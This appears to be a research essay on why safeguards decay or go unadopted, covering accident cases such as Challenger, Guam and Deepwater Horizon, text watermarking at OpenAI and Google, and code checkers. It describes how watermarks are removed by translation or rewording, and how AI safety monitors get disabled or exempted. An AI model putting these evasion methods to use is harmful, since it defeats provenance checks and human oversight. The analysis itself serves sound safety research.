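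In June 2026, the judge refused to decide that case in Meta's favor without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an internal statement that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase engagement. But the judge had to read the evidence at that stage in the way most favorable to the states, and found only that a jury could reasonably believe them.

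The trial began in August. In its second week, before Zuckerberg was expected to testify, Meta ended it by agreeing to pay dozens of states up to $18 billion and add protections for children. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) also describes a separate case in New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation. In March, a jury there found thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

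A Los Angeles jury also found Meta to blame for young people's addiction to social media, and the company has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

The verdicts are evidence that Meta harmed or misled people, but a jury can reach that conclusion without deciding why the company turned down a particular safeguard. The settlements are even weaker evidence of motive, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger loss.

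### When a recorded cost explains a decision

Meta routinely measured how changes to its products affected use and revenue, so its files should contain estimates of lost use or revenue for safeguards it approved as well as for those it rejected. Such an estimate shows only that somebody considered the loss. The evidence that the loss led Meta to reject a safeguard is stronger if the person who made the decision gave it as the reason, or if the company approved the same safeguard once the loss was smaller.

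Companies also release safeguards that have commercial drawbacks. Facebook stopped running political advertisements between Election Day and the inauguration. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with filters that blocked most biology questions, even though customers complained. Supporters of the growth explanation can reply that these measures protected future revenue by helping the companies avoid scandal or regulation. That may be true, but if adopting a safeguard and rejecting one both count as self-interest, no evidence could count against the explanation.

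A testable version of this view is that, among safeguards with similar benefits, a company will reject the ones that reduce product use or revenue more. Researchers could check this with a list of everything a company's safety teams proposed over several years, including the estimated benefits, the estimated effects on use and revenue, and the final decisions. The list should cover tools such as text watermarks, which might send users to a rival, and features such as the ChatGPT router, which made people wait. If safeguards that reduced use or revenue were rejected far more often than similarly beneficial ones with little effect on either, that would be strong evidence for the growth explanation. The explanation would be much weaker if most of the rejected safeguards had weak evidence of benefit.

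Lawyers in the Meta cases may have seen enough internal records to start such a list. But plaintiffs have little reason to mention the costly safeguards that Meta approved, so their brief isn't enough to make the comparison.

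## The view that safety systems are worn down by daily pressure

Accident theorists argue that many safeguards weaken without anyone rejecting them. A list of proposals and refusals would miss these cases. Staff silence an alarm that keeps going off, or put off an inspection in a busy week, and nothing bad happens. The next small lapse then starts from a lower level of protection. On this view, an organization can lose most of its protection without anyone deciding against safety.

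### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen spent decades studying industrial hazards at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

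People constantly make small changes to how they work within this space, because rules can't cover every detail of a job. Rasmussen compares these changes to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers also push for efficiency, which keeps the company away from financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do things, which keeps them away from overload. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but only while the campaigns last.

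The safety boundary is also the hardest to see. A manager gets a report on costs every month, and a worker feels overload the same day. But hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so when one fails, the others usually prevent an accident and nobody notices the failure. Whether a shortcut is safe may also depend on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, schedule and crew had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect.

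If this is right, punishing the person who made the last mistake achieves little, because another mistake would probably have set off the accident later. Adding a safety margin may not help much either, since people adapt and use it up. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are to it, and to let them practice working near it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

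The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in cold weather. NASA had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, so managers appeared to have knowingly risked the crew's lives.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time damage appeared, engineers treated it as a possible danger, studied it, and formally recorded why the risk was acceptable. Then the shuttle flew and came back. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had accepted last time, so the limit of acceptable damage rose. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, meaning that departures from a standard gradually become the standard.

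If each review accepts 20% more damage than the one before, no single increase looks reckless, but after ten reviews the accepted damage is about six times the original limit.

NASA had reasons for its confidence. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and because the repairs seemed to work, the agency came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A second O-ring had also stopped the gas each time the first eroded. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA then waived its requirements for the seals. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" and calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

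The damage to the seals did not stand out at the time, because the shuttle came back from every mission with faults in many parts. In a later article, *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that this is why the O-ring damage, and the foam debris that preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, looked like clear danger signals only afterwards.

Vaughan's account is a warning to companies that rely on formal reviews. NASA reviewed the O-rings repeatedly, but a review offers little protection if reviewers compare each exception with the previous one instead of the original standard.

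Drift doesn't remove the element of choice, though. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to convince managers that flying was unsafe. Somebody still decided that the engineers had to prove the danger, when NASA could have required proof that the launch was safe. Drift may explain why that decision seemed normal.

### How a busy month can use up the time for prevention

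Drift can also speed itself up. Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* that companies so often fail to benefit from improvement methods that work because of a feedback loop. A team that is short of time can work longer hours or cut back on maintenance, training and finding the causes of faults. Cutting back frees time at once and does no visible harm for a while. Then faults increase and take up more of the team's time, which leaves even less for prevention.

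Suppose a team looks after the safety monitors at an AI company and has 400 working hours a month. It spends 320 hours answering alarms and the other 80 fixing the causes of false alarms, which is just enough to keep the number of false alarms steady. In January, the team has to spend 32 hours on a product launch, and it takes them from the 80 hours for fixes. Every two hours taken from fixes add one hour of alarm work to each later month.

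| Month | Launch work | Answering alarms | Left for prevention (80 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 320 | 48 |
| February | 0 | 336 | 64 |
| March | 0 | 344 | 56 |
| April | 0 | 356 | 44 |
| May | 0 | 374 | 26 |
| June | 0 | 401 | 0 |

By June, one request for 32 hours has used up all the time for prevention, and handling the alarms takes more hours than the team has. The quickest way to reduce that work is to silence the noisiest alarm.

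Recovering also takes more hours the longer the team waits. If extra prevention reduces alarm work at the same rate, the team could have recovered in February with 48 extra hours, 32 to catch up and 16 to cover that month's shortfall. In May, it would need 162 extra hours.

Managers can easily overestimate how well pressure on staff works. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager pushes staff to do six more hours of productive work per person each week. Each person finds two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, so the pressure seems three times as effective as it was. The manager concludes that the staff had been slacking and applies more pressure next time.

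The model came out of two projects at a large carmaker, and the researchers saw the same pattern in most of the organizations they studied, in industries from oil to semiconductors. This is good evidence that the loop exists. But the cases are mostly about productivity, so applying the model to safety tools is an extension. *The Capability Trap*, a later paper, uses the same idea to explain a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis, child abuse and the troubles of the US health care system. An idea applied this broadly needs to be tested in a way that could show it is wrong.

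One such test is to compare teams with different amounts of spare time. If the monitoring team had 32 spare hours in January, it could do the launch work without taking time from prevention, and the loop would never start. The theory therefore predicts that safeguards decay faster in teams with no spare time, even when the tools and managers are the same.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a tool for preventing such crashes, the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system. It alerts air traffic controllers, with a sound and a signal on their screens, when an aircraft is too low or about to be, so that they can warn the pilots.

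At Guam, the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system worked only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. That ring covers less than 4% of the area within 55 miles and excludes the approach to the runway, which is much closer to the radar. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, explains that staff chose this setting to stop numerous nuisance alarms. They reportedly agreed to use it only until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The chronology and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* show many chances to notice the restricted coverage.

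| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Staff prepared the new setting |
| January 1994 | The NTSB closed an earlier recommendation to keep blocked areas small, because the FAA had issued guidance |
| February 1995 | The setting took effect |
| July 1995 | An evaluation of the Guam facility recorded that the warnings were blocked |
| April 1996 | New software kept the setting, and the NTSB closed a recommendation for a national review of these systems, which the FAA had completed |
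| August 6, 1997 | Flight 801 crashed |
| August 23, 1997 | The FAA restored the system after adjusting it |

The FAA's rules did not reveal the problem either. The FAA (1997) told investigators in writing that turning the system off required a waiver and that Guam never had one. That rule did not apply because the system was officially running, even though it excluded nearly every aircraft from its checks.

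The repair is the best evidence for drift. The temporary setting had been in force for two and a half years, yet the FAA replaced it within 17 days of the crash. The adjusted system still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which controllers evidently could tolerate. Probably nobody had returned to the problem earlier because the temporary setting had stopped the alarms. It is hard to believe that anyone had weighed 18 alarms a day against the risk of a crash and accepted the risk.

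In conclusions that the FAA reproduces in *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the NTSB gives the probable cause of the accident as the captain's failure to prepare and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to check what the captain was doing. The captain's tiredness and the airline's poor training contributed to those failures. The FAA's blocking and poor management of the warning system contributed to the accident but were not its main cause.

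The NTSB also concluded that a fully working system would have raised a warning about 64 seconds before impact, early enough to save the aircraft. That is plausible, but it depends on the controller responding to the warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) notes that a separate warning system on the controller's other display raised an alert about six seconds before the crash, which continued for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The controller, who was supposed to be monitoring the flight, missed the alert.

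### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the fire and gas alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). Williams said he had reported this to supervisors, who told him they had orders to leave it that way.

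Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed this. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms and part of an April inspection report that found no gas detectors inhibited. Both accounts may be partly true. The rig had 27 combustible gas detectors, according to the National Academies, so some could have sounded while others stayed silent.

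An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound the alarm. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), a critique by the maritime news site gCaptain, argues that inhibiting a detector is sensible in places such as a welding shop, where smoke is normal, because the officers on the bridge can still see the warning.

On the night of the explosion, those officers got several gas warnings. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that nobody on the bridge shut down the engines, though doing so might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. Transocean had not given them training or procedures for when to shut the engines down. An inhibited alarm doesn't explain that failure, because the officers who could have acted had been warned.

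The Coast Guard traced the disaster to the failure to prevent the blowout, the uncontrolled release of oil and gas from the well. It listed the bypassed alarms and shutdown systems among the faults that made it harder to prevent or limit what followed. A louder alarm could have warned sleeping crew members sooner, but it might not have saved the 11 who died, because witnesses last saw them on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, close to where the gas came up.

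Another bypassed system on the rig fits the idea of normalized deviance more closely. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, had a safety feature that cut the panel's power if flammable gas might get in. The crew kept this feature bypassed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. A colleague had told the chief electrician that it had been bypassed for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". A former Transocean engineer told gCaptain that the claim about the fleet was wrong and reported always keeping the feature on. If so, not every crew in the company came to accept the bypass, even under similar pressure.

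### Uber's test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her, so it failed to predict her path. It recognized that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake hard for no reason.

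The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's, and the two systems might have sent the brakes conflicting commands. Volvo's later simulations suggested that its braking system would have avoided the collision in most versions of the event.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which the NTSB blamed on a poor safety culture. The NTSB did not mention the one-second delay or the disabled Volvo system in its statement of probable cause.

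Turning off the factory automatic braking and delaying the software's reaction were deliberate engineering choices, so they are weak examples of gradual drift. Uber's staffing changes are a better example. In late 2017 it went from two people in each test car to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Each change might have been tolerable alone, but combined with the two engineering choices, they left one distracted person as the only protection. This illustrates Rasmussen's point that people cannot judge whether their own shortcut is safe without knowing what shortcuts everyone else is taking.

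False alarms played a part in all three cases and explain much of how staff came to limit these systems. Drift offers a reason why settings that should have been temporary stayed in place. This explanation fits Guam well, Deepwater Horizon fairly well and Uber's software poorly.

### Hindsight

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. Accident inquiries are especially prone to this hindsight bias because investigators start with the accident and work backward to its causes, so their reports leave out the many faults that did no harm.

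Rasmussen recognized that workers almost never follow every rule exactly, which is why "working to rule" is a form of strike. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find somebody who broke a rule. The same objection applies to blaming drift, because nearly every organization has an overdue repair or an exception that somebody forgot to cancel.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 industrial sites have let their alarms decay, and that 1% of those have a serious accident, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The decayed sites have 30 accidents and the others have 14. Inquiries will find decayed alarms in 30 of the 44 accidents, or 68%, so drift will look like the usual cause even though 99% of the sites with decayed alarms had no accident. Inquiries would also find decayed alarms in 68% of accidents if 68% of all sites had them and the alarms made no difference.

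The altitude warning systems offer rare evidence from sites that had no crash. After the Guam accident, the FAA tested 192 of them and reported that all but two were working properly. Dunham's *Summary of FAA MSAW Review* describes interviews at ten facilities, where nearly everyone complained of repeated nuisance alarms. So the pressure that led to the setting at Guam was common, but it apparently rarely led to a blockage on that scale.

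The count of two is probably too low. A closer look at ten locations found wrong altitude settings at three facilities, two of them off by hundreds of feet. The system at Aspen, Colorado, was out of service because of false alerts, although the FAA had told pilots it was out. News On 6's *Low-level radar system faulted in fatal crashes*, citing USA Today, reports that programming errors had blocked warnings over wide areas near busy airports such as Chicago's, and that some controllers had put cardboard over the speakers. Partial decay seems to have been fairly common, and most cases did not end in a crash.

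Finding drift after an accident is therefore weak evidence that drift caused it. Drift can still do harm, but a missing layer of protection matters only when the other layers fail, which is rare.

### Evidence from before an accident

Better evidence would come from records that an organization keeps while nothing is going wrong. If the theory is right, these records should show more disabled alarms over time, temporary exceptions that outlast their purpose, and a growing backlog of prevention work. Sites where this happens should later have more accidents or near misses than similar sites where it doesn't.

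Some measurements of this decline exist for one rig, Deepwater Horizon. An audit in the month of the explosion found severely corroded electrical equipment in areas where gas might collect. The Coast Guard also found that the rig's blowout preventer had gone more than ten years without recertification, although the manufacturer's guidelines called for recertification every three to five years. gCaptain objects that this interval was recommended, not required, but the delay could still have been measured before the explosion. Without the same figures for rigs that had no blowout, nobody can tell how unusual Deepwater Horizon's condition was.

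Overrides of allergy warnings rose over time at one hospital, though a gradual drift in safety practice is not the only possible cause.

In Dunham's review, controllers and other operational staff generally did not know where the blocked areas were, how to find out, or who could approve them. This suggests a simple test, in which an organization asks its staff to list every disabled alarm and compares their answers with the actual settings. Alarms that nobody knows are disabled are more worrying than a long list that staff know about and compensate for, which could still be safe. At Palm Springs, for example, controllers routinely switched off part of the coverage on clear days, when pilots can usually see the ground.

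The FAA also tested its systems directly by flying its own aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the warnings went off. At Florence, South Carolina, it found a blocked area that nobody had known about. An AI company could test its live monitors in the same way by planting records of known misbehavior.

None of the AI cases has a record like this. OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests before the Hugging Face breach can look like drift in hindsight, but the company has not published how often staff had let tests continue after earlier alerts, or whether this was becoming more common. A dated log of every disabled monitor, raised threshold and exemption from the 30-minute pause rule would help show which mechanism was at work. If exemptions rose when the team was overloaded and fell when it got more staff, Repenning and Sterman's loop would be a good explanation. If staff cited each exemption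 as a precedent for the next, Vaughan's account would fit better. If the number of exemptions stayed flat for years before an accident, it would need a different explanation.

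## Cases where the same tool ran in one place and not in another

One company's log can show how its safeguards changed, but not how they would have fared elsewhere, so it can't settle the main dispute over why tools go unused. Engineers who blame cost or false alarms think a tool's quality largely decides whether an organization uses it, while those who blame missing owners or growth targets think the organization matters more. If quality decides, the same tool should fare about equally well wherever somebody tries it.

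The same errors can matter more in one place than another. Where a harm is rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false alarms, and Anthropic left its broad biology filter off a model it considered less dangerous. A fair comparison therefore needs similar stakes as well as the same tool. No pair of cases fully meets that standard, but the cases involving text watermarks and code checkers come close enough to be useful.

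### How a secret key marks text

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark slightly steers that pick.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues describe a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to choose a random set of "green" tokens, then makes them a little more likely. Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and the next word is equally likely to be "tasty" or "delicious". If only "tasty" is green, its chance might rise from 50% to 60%. The green set changes with the preceding text, so the output doesn't favor "tasty" overall, and a reader without the key notices nothing.

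A detector with the same key works out which tokens were green at each position and counts how many of them the text contains. If half of all tokens are green at each position, ordinary text will be about 50% green by chance. Suppose marked text is 60% green and the company accepts a false-positive rate of about 1%.

| Length of text | Green tokens expected in ordinary text | Green tokens expected in marked text | Green tokens needed for a flag | Share of marked texts caught |
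|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | 117 | About 70% |
| 400 tokens | 200 | 240 | 224 | About 95% |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | 434 | Over 99.9% |

The same watermark is mediocre on a long email and nearly perfect on an essay, so a claim about a watermark's effectiveness means little without the text length and the false-positive rate.

The method also needs the model to have a real choice of words. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model will write "Paris" whatever color that word is. Computer code is hard to mark for the same reason.

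If the green set depends on the four preceding tokens, changing one token destroys the evidence at that position and the next four. A position keeps its evidence only if its own token and the four before it are unchanged, so replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves evidence at only about 24% of positions (0.75 to the fifth power).

### The detector OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had a working text watermark by about the middle of 2023. The Decoder (2024), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". According to internal documents described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text, so that figure may not hold for a single paragraph.

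In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, according to the Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024). Almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't.

People often leave out the condition about a rival, which makes the result sound like a general dislike of watermarks. "Less" is also vague. If those users each cut their use by a tenth, ChatGPT would lose about 3% of its use, but if they all left, it would lose nearly 30%. Still, the two surveys explain why a company might hesitate, since detection would mostly benefit teachers and readers, while OpenAI would lose customers.

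OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier. Its text watermark survived some paraphrasing, but people could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text.

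The company also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. A watermark detector would correctly show that ChatGPT had helped, but a teacher might treat help with grammar as cheating. Detectors that classify text by its style have a different problem, which is that they may mislabel such people's own writing as a machine's.

OpenAI had earlier released a detector that judged text by its style, but withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age. The company therefore released a poor detector and held back a much better one. This is some evidence against the view that a tool's quality determines whether it is deployed, although the failure of the first detector may have made OpenAI more cautious about the next.

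### Google's test on 20 million responses

Google DeepMind built a text watermark called SynthID-Text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain that it picks each token through a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number, called a seed.
2. It draws candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times, and pairs them at random.
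3. The seed gives each token a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, and a random choice breaks ties.
4. The winners meet in another round with new scores, until one token remains.

The tournament can mark text without making any word more common on average. In a single round where "tasty" and "delicious" are equally likely, "tasty" has a 75% chance of winning if it scores 1 and "delicious" scores 0, because it loses only when both candidates are "delicious". Its chance is 25% if the scores are reversed and 50% if they are equal, which averages out to the original 50%. But the winning token scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in ordinary text, and the detector can measure that difference. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence for each token.

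Google then tested the watermark on live users of Gemini, its chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The rate of thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down by 0.02%. Both differences favored the watermark but were small enough to be chance.

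In a smaller controlled test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark added 0.57% to the time one of Google's small open models needed for each token, and that share would be smaller on a larger model. By October 2024, Google was watermarking responses in Gemini.

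Random assignment makes the live test strong evidence that the watermark did not make answers noticeably worse. But users rated only the answers, so the test did not measure how they would feel about a teacher using the watermark to check their homework. Google's test and OpenAI's survey measured different things, and both results could be right.

OpenAI has since reported results similar to Google's. In earlier ChatGPT tests, watermarking did not change the rate of thumbs-down ratings or other product measures. Its current watermark also has a negligible effect on speed. Worse answers and slower replies are therefore poor explanations for OpenAI's delay.

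### Which reasons separate the two companies

Most of OpenAI's stated reasons applied equally to both companies, so they can't by themselves explain why only one company acted.

| Reason against a text watermark | Did it apply to Google? |
|---|---|
| Rewording or translation can remove the mark | Yes, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing weaken it |
| It may stigmatize people writing in a second language | Yes, once teachers or employers can check text |
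| A low error rate still produces many false positives in total | Yes, once many people run the detector |
| Users may move to a rival without a watermark | Yes, but Google probably had less to lose |

The companies may have weighed the same drawbacks differently. The commercial reason explains the difference better, because OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT while Google earned most of its money from advertising. Students, who have the most to fear from a detector, may also have made up a larger share of ChatGPT's users. The companies also used different methods, and OpenAI's watermark may have been weaker in 2023, although its internal figure of 99.9% doesn't suggest that.

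The biggest problem with the comparison is that Google did not release everything OpenAI was holding back. A watermark protects readers only if somebody can check for it. Google opened applications for its SynthID Detector in May 2025, but a year later only journalists, researchers and media professionals could get access, through a waiting list, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. Gemini users whose teachers couldn't run the detector had little reason to object to the watermark.

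Google therefore deployed the watermark, which users don't notice, and restricted the detector, which they might object to. OpenAI could have done the same in 2023. Its users' fear of false accusations was a reason to restrict the detector, but a weak reason not to add the watermark. Withholding the watermark also had a lasting downside, because a detector released later can't find a watermark in text that never had one.

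### Where text watermarks ran in late 2026

OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text in October 2026, but only in the European Union, where the law now requires it. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark in any country.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
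|---|---|---|---|
| Text that carries a watermark | Gemini's responses, since 2024 | ChatGPT's text in the EU, and other developers' products if they choose it | Text from new Claude models, worldwide |
| Method | SynthID | textGrain, OpenAI's own | A version of SynthID |

OpenAI's textGrain uses the key to choose among several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the model's original ones. In OpenAI's tests, it caught a similar or higher share of marked text compared with SynthID. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that textGrain caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection dropped to 17% when a quarter of the words changed. In a separate test across the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI's detection rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian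 to 69.0% for Spanish before the company strengthened the mark in languages where detection was weaker.

These numbers support OpenAI's doubts about the tool's quality. A teacher who relied on this detector would miss most cheats who reworded their essays. But the tool works equally well in Paris and New York, and ChatGPT marks its text by default only in Paris. This is the closest of the watermark comparisons because the company, the product and the tool are all the same. It shows that a legal duty can outweigh the company's doubts, though the doubts may have been sincere.

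Anthropic, under the same law, marks text everywhere. United Nations University's explanation is that one global behavior is simpler and cheaper than a separate version for Europe. According to InfoQ (2026), the mark adds no delay and doesn't change prices. OpenAI could also have avoided maintaining two versions by marking text everywhere. It said, as quoted by Rijo, that starting with one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

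Claude's watermark annoyed many people, even though Gemini had apparently been adding something similar for some time, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out. Users evidently react to the news of a watermark as well as to its effect on the text, and Google's ratings could not measure the reaction to the news. The complaints don't show how many people stopped using Claude.

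OpenAI treats images differently from text. It has added Google's SynthID watermark to images since May 2026 and to audio since July, and anyone can check a file on its website, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The reason could be that image watermarks are harder to remove, since they can survive a screenshot while rewording often removes a text watermark. Incentives could explain the difference equally well, because far fewer users worry about a teacher checking their images than their writing.

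Much of the deployment gap in text watermarking is now in detection. OpenAI's text detector is open only to approved researchers and similar institutions. The company says it keeps the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Scott Aaronson, who worked on OpenAI's watermark, said he was "gratified" that the EU's law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detector, according to *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

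### Infer and the nightly list

Facebook's use of Infer allows a closer comparison, because the company tried the same tool in two ways. Infer is a static analyzer, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it. For instance, it might detect that an app will crash if a user's profile has no photo.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that Infer at first checked the code of Facebook's Android apps every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives, but the developers fixed almost none of the problems they were assigned.

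The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues comment on a developer's change before it joins the main code. Infer's reports now appeared as comments on the change. Developers fixed over 70% of what it reported, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same as before. If 80% to 85% of the reports were correct, developers were fixing most of the real problems.

Twenty to thirty reports is a small sample, but chance can't explain such a large gap. If developers had a 70% chance of fixing each report on the nightly list, independently of the others, the probability of their fixing at most one out of 20 would be far below one in a million.

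The developers explained that to deal with an item on the list, they had to put aside their current problem and remember how another piece of code worked. During review, they already had the code in mind and were expecting comments on it. Infer's comment also goes to the person who made the change, so nobody has to work out who should fix the problem. Moving the findings into review therefore gave each one an owner as well as better timing, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

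Facebook used the same tool in both places but on different code, so the findings also differed. A nightly check of all the code turns up old problems, many of them in code that has run for years without trouble, while a review covers only new changes. Developers may have been right to think the old problems were less urgent.

Growth is a poor explanation here. Fixing a crash is good for the business, and Facebook wanted people to use Infer in both periods.

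### Google's rules for code checkers

Google's experience shows that putting findings into code review is not enough. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's three attempts to use FindBugs, a checker for Java code.

| How Google presented the findings | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nightly results on a central dashboard | Few developers used it, because it was outside their normal work |
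| A company-wide week in 2009 for reviewing and fixing the findings | Engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44%, but developers fixed only 16% |
| Automatic comments during code review | Developers lost confidence because of false positives, and Google dropped the comments in 2011 |

In the 2009 event, developers fixed only 640 of the 1,746 warnings that engineers had reviewed and thought worth reporting. Most of the rest were apparently real faults that nobody considered worth the time to fix. FindBugs also failed in code review, where Infer later succeeded, which shows that quality matters as well as placement.

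Google's later system, Tricorder, also comments during code review, but it has strict rules about which checks may run. A check's findings must be easy to understand and fix, and the check must be able to make a real difference to the code. Fewer than 10% of its findings can be "effective false positives", which Google defines as findings that developers see and take no positive action on. Developers can click "Not useful" on any comment. If the rate of those clicks passes 10% for a check, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its author improves it.

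This gives every check an owner with a reason to reduce false alarms, and it removes bad checks before developers start ignoring the good ones. Its weakness is that a check for a rare but disastrous mistake might fail the test. Google allows essentially no effective false positives for a check that stops code from being built. Before turning on such a check, its engineers fix every existing instance of the mistake in the company's code.

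Google's definition makes the debate about quality harder to settle because it counts a finding as a false positive if developers don't act on it, and whether they act depends partly on how the finding is delivered. By that definition, nearly all of Infer's findings were false positives when they came as a nightly list, but at most about 30% were when the same analysis reported them in code review. An engineer who drops a tool because "people find it useless" may be blaming the tool for a fault in the workflow.

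Google's surveys also suggest that the same type of warning can be more useful when it comes early. Developers thought 74% of the problems flagged while they were building their code were real, compared with only 21% of the same kinds of problems in code already in use. This is probably partly because testing and review had already caught many of the serious mistakes in the older code.

### A cleaner test

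A company could separate timing from the other changes in the Infer case by taking only findings in new code and sending each one to the developer who wrote that code. A random half would appear during review, and the rest would go on a list the next morning. If developers fixed 70% of the first group and 65% of the second, timing would matter little, and ownership or the age of the code would better explain Facebook's result. If they fixed almost none of the second group, timing would be the main cause. The company could also test the effect of the findings' quality by using a stricter threshold for half of each group.

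The same design would work for a classifier that flags chatbot users in distress. Reviewers would see some flags during the conversation and others in a list the next day, with the same classifier, threshold and number of staff hours. The company should follow up with every flagged user and give urgent cases immediate attention in both groups.

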